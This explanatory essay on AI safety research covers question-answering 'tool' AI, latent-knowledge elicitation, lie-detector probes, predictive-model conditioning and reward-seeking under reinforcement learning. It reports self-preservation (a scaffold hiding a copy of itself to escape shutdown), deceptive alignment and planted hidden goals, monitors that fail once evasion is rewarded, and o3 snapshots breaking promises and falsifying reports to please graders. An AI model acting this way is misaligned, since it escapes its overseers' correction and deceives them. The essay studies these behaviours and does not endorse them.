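The manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that checks every logical step. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find by trial and error than a general proof.

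Almost all of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents working together and millions of dollars.

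This looks a lot like Karnofsky's tool. A person asks a question, the system returns an answer, and nothing else in the world has to change. Proofs also avoid Yudkowsky's worry that people must take answers on faith, because a simple program can check a proof that nobody fully understands. Most questions don't have answers that can be checked this way. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus made this point about an earlier set of OpenAI results. Mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, while cancer research and most real-world decisions do not.

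The results are also weaker evidence for non-agentic AI than the use of single prompts makes them seem, because OpenAI did not build the model to be non-agentic. A system that works on a problem for hours has to choose which ideas to pursue and when to give up, and Branwen says making this kind of choice improves a system's answers. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with compressed summaries of what the model tried, so outsiders can see little of how it reached the rest. A prompt can also contain more than a plain question. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of one prompt OpenAI released was meant to get the model to put in the necessary effort.

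OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, at a total computing cost of about $2,000. According to eWeek, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said that the public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, working with full autonomy from a generic prompt and without internet access. The model therefore didn't need to look anything up online for these problems, but it still chose how to use its computing time.

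These cases show that a system can produce very valuable answers with few affordances. They don't show that it could do so without goal-directedness, because nobody has produced comparable results with a model designed to lack it.

### Turning a question-answerer into an agent

Even if someone does build such a model, other people can use it to make an agent. Suppose the owner of an online shop has a system that answers every question honestly and with good calibration. The owner wants to make £10,000 this month and writes a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and uses its outputs:

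1. The scaffold stores the goal and a log of what has happened so far.
2. It asks the model to list ten things the shop could do next.
3. For each option, it asks how likely the shop is to make £10,000 this month if it does this, given everything in the log.
4. It carries out the option with the highest probability, perhaps by changing a price or sending an email.
5. It adds the result to the log and goes back to step 2.

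The model supplies the intelligence, while the scaffold supplies a goal in step 1 and affordances in step 4. The scaffold chooses the action *a* that maximises P(*G* | *h*, *a*), the probability of the goal *G* given the history *h* and action *a*. This is Karnofsky's tool with the execution step put back in. He relied on programmers being able to separate the two steps, but that separability also makes them easy to rejoin.

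The resulting agent can act to preserve itself even though the model has no wish to survive. Suppose the shop has a 60% chance of reaching its target if the scaffold keeps running and a 10% chance if it stops. The hosting company has a 20% chance of shutting the scaffold down, so the overall chance of success is 50%. One option on the list is a new advertisement, which would raise the chance of success to 65% if the scaffold keeps running. Another is to put a hidden copy of the scaffold on a second server, which would cut the chance of a shutdown to 5%.

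| Option | Chance of a shutdown | Chance of reaching £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 20% | 50% |
| Run the advertisement | 20% | 54% |
| Make a hidden copy | 5% | 57.5% |

The scaffold makes the hidden copy, and every number the model gave it could be accurate. Training the model to be more honest wouldn't help, because the scaffold uses honest forecasts to choose the harmful action.

An agent built this way has some safety advantages. Its goal is written in its code, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning might have a goal that nobody wrote down or knows how to find. Its log records every option it considered. A programmer could also have it wait for approval before each action, though the owner might get tired of approving actions and remove this step.

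The model might even recommend the scaffold. *Tools want to become agents* notes that when someone asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the AI itself. If the shop owner asks how to make £10,000, the best honest answer may be to let the AI run the shop. The AI could give this answer because it accurately predicted what would work, even if it had no desire to be free.

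### Misuse and other people's agents

Bengio and colleagues accept that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps for military or economic reasons, and that humans could lose control as a result. This could happen even if the person responsible didn't want it to. For example, a company might only want higher profits and fail to notice what its agent was doing to get them.

Bengio and colleagues propose three kinds of protection: guardrails built from Scientist AI itself, security around access to it, and laws. A guardrail could block requests for instructions on making a weapon. It would have more trouble detecting a scaffold, since a question such as which of three emails is most likely to get a reply might come from either a shop owner or a scaffold. Security matters because anyone who steals the model could run it without the guardrail.

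Neither measure helps if the people in charge of the system misuse it. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Branwen quotes, Bostrom warns that an oracle working as intended could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. It would therefore matter who can use a non-agentic AI, who can change its guardrail and who can check what those people do.

Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so they would have to be stopped by security measures. This is a reasonable reply to the Singularity Institute, which was working on such theories. But it also means that designing a safe tool doesn't solve the problem, because a reckless developer can ignore that design too.

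Competition makes this more likely. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars, and they expect rivalry between companies and between countries to favour ever more autonomous systems. They think only global coordination can stop this. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI without building dangerous agents. The mathematics results give some support to this hope for research, where an answer is often most of what people want, but less for trading or warfare, where waiting for a person to act can mean losing.

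A safe question-answerer could also make other people's agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that better tools for planning and forecasting would speed up agents once they arrive. It considers the unusual proposal to develop agents sooner and slow down work on tools, so that the first powerful agents have weaker tools to use. This makes sense only if agents are inevitable, and it would give people less time to learn how to control them.

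Non-agentic AI could still help people who want to use agents safely, for example by estimating the harm an agent's next action might do. But the agent's owner has to install this check and obey it, or someone else has to force them to.

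## Getting a model to report what it knows

A check on an agent's actions also depends on the model reporting the harm it foresees. A model can learn a great deal about the world in order to predict well but leave much of it out of its answers. Researchers call this hidden information latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report it.

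### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI that runs it contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate how good some of these predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video gets the highest rating from that model.

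Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos would look equally good. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond even after the theft, its calculations must contain information about the picture. The owner would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

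Christiano and colleagues look for clear cases of knowledge instead of defining it formally. One such case is a model that correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. They also stick to plain questions about the physical world, where a wrong answer is unmistakably wrong.

The developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell.

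### Direct translation and human simulation

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's own information into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator would find the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator instead predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

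| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain no thefts that fool people, so both reporters get a perfect score. But if people make labeling mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if they mislabel ten of 1,000 videos, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

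Choosing the simpler reporter wouldn't reliably help, because translation can get harder as the predictor grows, while simulating a person doesn't. Translation is especially likely to get harder if the predictor describes the world in terms very unlike ours. For example, counting the people in a room is easy for someone who thinks in terms of people, but much harder from a description of every atom.

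### Two training fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by having a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" describe a plausible case in which it fails. One such case, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method, because they want a method that works in the worst case.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who happens to check flaws 12, 17 and 90 will think the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer will now give wrong answers in training, while the direct translator will be right.

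The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter agrees with the operator every time, so training doesn't favor the direct translator. But it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. Having AI assistants teach people more physics would help, but the predictor might learn things faster than the assistants can explain them.

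Another proposal relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor may establish that the thief has taken the diamond well before it calculates the rest of the video. The direct translator could answer at that point, while the human simulator needs the whole video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that use results from late in the predictor's calculation, and limit how much computing the reporters do themselves.

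Here the breaker imagines a thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond later only if nobody can notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A bad reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This shortcut is faster than honest translation, so the penalty could favour it.

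The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one of the fixes that other people later suggested, which is to reward reporters for giving more varied answers, since an honest reporter distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera. But a dishonest reporter could also get this reward by adding randomness to its answers. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

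*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the difficulty. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. A system with enough capability and information is truthful whenever it is honest, which is the reason for trying to train honesty by rewarding true answers. This can fail because the reward comes from an evaluator, and the system may learn to predict the evaluator's judgments instead.

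If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system could learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible will be such an "evaluation simulator". Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the result may still be an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. This second result assumes that training doesn't favour some systems over others that perform equally well. Real training does, and it might favour honest ones, so the theorem doesn't establish how likely failure is. But it does show that rewarding good answers can't guarantee honesty by itself.

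This problem remains even if the system has no goals. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) accepts that Scientist AI might withhold things it knows, but argues that people could trust its confident claims.

### Why calibration doesn't solve the problem

A well-calibrated language model can still mislead people about the diamond, because its probabilities are usually about which words people write. Suppose 100 videos show a diamond on its pedestal, but in 30 of them a thief has taken it and faked the picture. Viewers can't tell the difference, so they write "the diamond is safe" for 98% of the real videos and 98% of the faked ones. A model calibrated to predict what they write would give that sentence a probability of 98%, even though the diamond is safe in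 only 70 of the videos.

A model that gives this sentence a probability of 98% every time is perfectly calibrated about what viewers write. But only 70 of the diamonds are safe. Anyone who takes 98% as the chance that a diamond is safe will be overconfident by 28 percentage points.

The model might be able to tell the 30 faked videos from the rest, but training it to predict text would discourage it from using this information in its answers. If it gave the sentence 99% for the real diamonds and 1% for the faked ones, its average logarithmic penalty for predicting the viewers' words would be 1.43. If it gave 98% for every video, the penalty would be only 0.10. Better training on the same text would therefore make the model more like the human simulator.

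Developers could instead calibrate the model on whether the diamond is really there, but they would need to know the true answers. On the cases they can check, the direct translator and the human simulator are equally well calibrated. The two differ only where nobody can check, so the owner can't tell from a good record on easy cases which one is answering.

A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained on people's ratings may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) notes that larger models alone probably won't fix this, because the problem lies in what developers train models to do. Burns and colleagues therefore tried to read the model's knowledge from its internal activations instead of using its answers.

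### Early attempts to read activations

As a neural network processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that takes some of these numbers and gives a score, such as the probability that a statement is true. Training a probe usually requires labelled examples. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need labels, since people may not know the right ones.

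Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave the model each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activations for "Yes" and for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word came last. The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

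[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 get a total penalty of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, this probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. In another test, Burns and colleagues showed the models a series of wrong answers before each question. This didn't affect most models much, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model stayed high, at 83.8%.

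The probe was finding something related to truth, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the probe's training doesn't specifically favor truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe gets a perfect score if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds and does the reverse when it doesn't.

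They showed that this can happen in practice by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Probes that had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, and many learned to identify the added word instead. In another test, they added the opinion of a character, Alice, described as an expert everyone copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Although the prompt was artificial, the result is a small-scale example of the human simulator in the model's activations.

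Labelled examples give a probe more guidance. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. For example, a model checking addition for Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", where the model's answers were wrong.

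They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained to match Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87. The best probe they tested closed 75% of the gap between these two reference scores. A separate method flagged activations unlike those for Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

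These results suggest that a model can still represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But Mallen and colleagues created the errors by briefly fine-tuning models that could already do the tasks. A model that learned to imitate human beliefs from the start might represent the truth less clearly.

### Models that keep secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction hidden in its prompt, and one gave advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller AI then tried to guess each secret with help from various methods.

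The best methods used only the model's text, without looking inside the model. The researchers wrote the opening of its answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret seemed to have less effect. With these methods, the guesser succeeded over 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but the methods worked poorly for the secret word.

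Reading the activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations at that moment. The same methods looked much better on the secret word in an earlier draft. The researchers had trained those models almost entirely on text related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces of it. Much of the advantage disappeared when they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Experiments with planted secrets can therefore make reading a model's knowledge look easier than it is.

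### Lie detectors in 2026

A probe that detects one kind of falsehood can miss others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on the model Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five types of true and false statements. The probes did poorly when the model told users what they wanted to hear, or when the prompt asked it to play a dishonest person, which made true statements go against its instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose probe improved detection by only 0.032 AUROC, compared with 0.108 from picking the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them most and build a probe for that.

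von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what earlier probes were detecting instead of lies. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and some in the role of a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A role-player isn't lying in the usual sense, but the researchers counted any answer that contradicted the ordinary assistant's belief as a lie, since it gives the reader the same false information.

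Many of the eight earlier probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same flat-earther prompt. In that setup, a probe can't succeed just by noticing which role the model is playing. Three further tests separated truth from things that often go with it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, so a false answer became more likely than a true one.
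- In the belief test, the model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared "[11]", which follows the instruction, with "(13)", which is correct.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts, including examples whose answers conflicted with instructions, passed all three. So the earlier failures came at least partly from the training examples, and better examples can fix some of them. But researchers can only separate truth from the alternatives they think of.

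The strongest result so far is in *Telling FIBS* (2026), where Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations. Half of these contained a falsehood that anyone could label by reading the conversation, usually a statement that contradicted something earlier in it. They then tested whether the probes could also detect lies that no reader could spot.

For this they used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Researchers had trained one of them to have the goal, so only its denials were lies. Without the written reasoning, the conversations had the same structure, and only the activations could reveal the lie. The best probe, a small neural network that combined activations from several layers and many words, distinguished lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged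 3% of the honest denials. In a related test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

Even at this accuracy, the probe would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. If 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, it would catch 94 of them but also flag 297 honest denials, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. The training conversations were mostly artificial, and only 5.5% contained written reasoning. The probes are meant to detect statements a model believes to be false, so they could miss a misleading answer made entirely of true statements.

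Hollinsworth and colleagues could score their probes on hidden goals only because researchers had planted those goals. In the vault, nobody would have labels for the thefts that fool everyone. A probe trained on the thefts people can see might learn to detect what people would believe, just as Farquhar's probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers training that depends only on a model's behaviour, so probes might avoid it, but human labels can bring back the same ambiguity.

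Activation oracles are a more ambitious way to look inside a model. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained language models on about a million examples to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An owner could then ask what the vault's predictor knows about the diamond, without training a separate probe for each question. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vague and invented answers among the oracles' problems, and says that users can't verify whether an answer is faithful to the activations. An oracle may also reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, in which case the owner could have worked out the answer from the text alone.

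Further training can also break a working probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes research in which probes for deception got worse after reinforcement learning if they had been trained on a different kind of task, while probes trained on the same kind of task kept working. The model still had the information, but the older probes no longer read it correctly. The paper also cites Gupta and Jenner's 2025 finding that some activation monitors become highly vulnerable once training rewards a model for evading them. Developers who reward a model whenever a probe rates its answers as honest may therefore teach it to get that rating rather than to be honest, much as the reporter in the vault could learn to satisfy the people who labelled its videos.

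## Language models as predictors that can be asked questions

Nobody can yet reliably read a model's hidden knowledge, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use a predictor without doing so. It suggests that a language model fresh from pretraining may simply be a predictor, with no goal of its own. People could then use it as an oracle by choosing the text it continues.

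### Conditioning a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues compare pretraining to predicting what a set of cameras will show. A language model's "camera" is the whole process by which people write about events, websites publish the writing, and developers collect and filter it into training data. To predict that data well, the model has to represent some of the world behind the text, much as the vault's predictor had to represent the thief.

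A prompt works as evidence about the world that produced the text, and using it this way is called conditioning. If we learned that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we would infer that the treasure is probably there today. In the same way, a model given the opening of a text infers what sort of situation would have produced it, and continues the text to fit.

A language model continues a text by predicting what someone would write next, so it doesn't need to choose words for their effects. This assumes that each output is the model's best prediction. A model that chose early words to make later ones easier to predict would already be steering towards an outcome.

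People can also condition the model only on things the cameras could record. They can show it a page on which somebody calls a proof correct, but they can't condition it on the proof being correct. Hubinger and colleagues met this limit when they gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the problem of making AI do what its developers intend). The model generated text saying there was no single solution. When they labelled the document as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it generated an introduction promising a full solution. The label made the document more confident, but they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt at the problem.

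### A research paper dated 2036

Suppose someone in December 2026 wants better alignment research than exists at that time. They give a model the web address of a respected journal, a date in December 2036 and the same ambitious title. If all goes well, the model predicts how the field will develop and writes the paper that researchers are most likely to have published by then.

But the model's training data contains no text from 2036, and it contains many texts that people wrote earlier and gave a future date, so the most likely author may be someone writing fiction in 2026. Hubinger and colleagues found signs of this in a version of GPT-3.5, which often judged newspaper articles fake if they were dated after 2022, even when it had judged the same articles real with earlier dates. The results were erratic, and an article judged fake with the date 2050 might be judged real with 2100. Developers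 could label all training text with its true date and web address, or train the model in date order so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. A user could also make a parody less likely by adding other researchers' reviews of the paper.

A model that does predict the real future has a worse problem, because the most likely author of the paper may be a dangerous AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a full solution to alignment might be so hard for people to write that a paper containing one is more likely to come from a deceptive AI that published it to manipulate readers.

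The effect follows from Bayes' rule. The numbers below are invented and include a 50% chance that a dangerous AI would publish a fake solution if it existed.

| Paper requested | Chance that a dangerous AI exists by then | Chance of the paper if it doesn't | Chance of the paper if it does | Chance that a dangerous AI exists, given the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest improvement, dated 2036 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
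| Full solution, dated 2036 | 10% | 1% | 50% | 85% |
| Full solution, dated 2027 | 1% | 0.01% | 50% | 98% |

Asking for text from an earlier date lowers the chance that a dangerous AI exists by then, but it lowers the chance of an honest solution even more. The method is also circular. If dangerous AI is unlikely by 2036, asking for text from 2036 is fairly safe, but people also need the answer less.

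Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that describe a world in which AI progress has stalled, perhaps after a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. Such a prompt can lower the predicted chance that a dangerous AI wrote the text, but not below the chance that such an AI already exists in secret today, because a powerful AI could fake any evidence in the prompt. Splitting the work into many modest requests avoids improbable prompts, but the risks add up. If each request independently had a 1% chance of producing a dangerous AI's text, a hundred requests would have a 63% chance of producing such text at least once.

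Nobody has shown a model writing a manipulative paper for this reason. The closest evidence in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is an article about the future of AI that GPT-3.5 ended by crediting "an AI writer". This shows that a model can attribute text to an AI, but it is weak evidence of whether a model would predict a malicious AI, or predict one well enough to fool an expert. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the predictor needn't be superintelligent to be dangerous. They compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, whom it would be unwise to trust.

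By 2036, people will also have read the answers of predictive models, possibly including this one. In training, the model's answers never affected the text it had to predict, so it was neither rewarded nor penalised for considering such effects. If it considers them when deployed, the self-fulfilling predictions described for oracles become possible again. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking about a world where nobody reads the answer because of a random draw, as with the counterfactual oracle. But another AI in that world might predict the answer and act on it, so they conclude that the user probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI, which rules out most plausible versions of 2036.

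This limits what a user can safely ask for. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Asking for more almost guarantees that the model will predict an AI author, even if the model could do the task. They hope that research within this limit will be enough to make the next generation of models safe. The limit may already matter in mathematics, because since OpenAI's release in October 2026, a batch of new proofs of long-open problems is evidence of an AI author.

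### Whether imitating people is safe

A predictor might pick up human drives even if the author it predicts is always human. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI that only imitates human goals could still outperform people, because many copies of it can run at once and share information quickly. With those advantages, ordinary human self-preservation or moral flaws could be enough to make it dangerous. They would rather train an AI to explain why people say and do things than to imitate people, and this later led them to separate claims from facts in the training data.

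Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, although Michael Cohen also co-wrote the Scientist AI proposal. Their basic argument is that no human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so an AI that did this would be a terrible imitation of a human. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

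Cohen and Hutter then answer six objections, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking control of its behaviour. One is deceptive alignment, in which a network acquires its own goal, imitates people faithfully during training so that nobody corrects it, and pursues the goal later. The short argument can't answer this objection by itself, because such a network's imitation would look excellent for as long as anyone was testing it. They also need the claim that training would be unlikely to produce such a network.

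An earlier theorem gives them some support. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that starts with no knowledge, can ask a human demonstrator what to do, and quickly comes to ask less often. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. This rules out many ways for small errors to grow into disasters. But a language model learns from a fixed collection of text by millions of authors and usually can't ask them questions.

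The theorem also compares the imitator with a person in the same position, and it is unclear what a person would do with an advanced AI's powers. None of the billions of people who have lived has killed everyone, but none of them could run a million copies of themselves or think a thousand times faster than their opponents, so history gives little evidence about this. If people haven't done it mainly because they don't want to, a good imitator should refrain too, but if some of them only lacked the power, an imitator with greater powers might not.

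Good imitation is not enough to prevent less extreme harms. Suppose one bookkeeper in 100,000 steals from their employer in a given year. A million perfect imitations of bookkeepers would then commit about ten thefts a year. Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only extinction, and it is strongest for an imitator that works at roughly human speed and in human numbers. Bengio and colleagues identify a way for more powerful imitators to cause harm, but don't show how likely it is.

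### How further training changes the predictor

Almost nobody uses a language model straight from pretraining. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a model that had gone through reinforcement learning might still be a predictor, but of a particular kind of author, such as a helpful assistant. Or it might have become something else, in which case their safety methods would no longer apply.

The more hopeful possibility has some mathematics behind it. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original predictor, known as a KL penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

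(original probability) × e^(reward/β).

This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original predictor as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose the original predictor gives a flattering answer 1% of the time and a plain one 99% of the time, and raters give the flattering answer a reward of 1 and the plain one 0. With β at 1, the trained model flatters 2.7% of the time. At 0.2 it flatters 60% of the time, and at 0.1, 99.6% of the time. The same formula applies in each case, but a weak penalty leaves very little of the original predictor's behaviour.

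*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines this penalty as a safety measure and shows that if the original model is a Bayesian predictor, keeping an advanced agent close to it does not reliably control what the agent does. The paper, which Bengio also co-authored, helps explain why the Scientist AI proposal avoids reinforcement learning rather than trying to restrain it.

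Experiments suggested that training a model to act makes it worse at predicting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Llama 2 and OLMo models predicted text before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The test used nine collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, news and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF models did worse on all nine, even the conversations, which resembled the data used to train them as assistants. They still did worse after Li and colleagues trained both versions further on the same text.

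These models had become good at predicting their own output. When they continued text they had written themselves, they gave the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the original models. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60 of the 100 answers to a prompt, so the models seemed to be filling in a fixed outline.

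Li and colleagues think there may be a fundamental reason for this. Someone carrying out a long plan needs to know what they will do next, so an agent benefits from making its own future predictable. A predictor of other people's text has to allow for everything they might write. The experiments fit this explanation but don't establish it, since they covered only a few models and one kind of training. Predicting arbitrary text is also a different skill from answering questions correctly, and the models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 were far from plain text predictors. As a practical matter, Li and colleagues suggest that a system needing both skills might use separate models for predicting and for acting.

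The industry has since moved further from pure predictors. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that pretraining took the vast majority of the computing power and that later training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that reinforcement learning now takes more computing power than pretraining on balance. For example, Beam's developers pretrained the model on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks. Developers also train models on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that a true base model, one that has learned little besides predicting ordinary text, still exists even inside the labs.

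### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pursue its grader's approval, where the grader is the process that scores its outputs. This is hard to detect, because a model whose goal is to help the user behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards helpful answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs about their graders.

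Researchers wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style while users prefer the alternative, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy uses the style its grader rewards in 80% of its programs and the second uses that same style in 30%, the grader's preference has shifted the model's behaviour by 50 percentage points. The conflict between grader and users matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

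The researchers put this information into training documents because models can recognise a prompt about graders as a test. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the researchers set users against developers, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

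| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after learning that the grader would reward finishing the task. It became mostly honest only after learning that honesty would score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account on OpenAI's blog, describes a similar result when the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

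In a question-answering system, this is another form of the human simulator from the vault example. Testing may not reveal the problem, since a model that behaves well whenever it predicts that it will be graded will pass the tests. Penalizing bad answers may only make it better at predicting what graders check.

These snapshots come from one run of an older model and lack the safety training that the public version received. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model side with its grader, but it doesn't always do so.

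### Why such traits might spread

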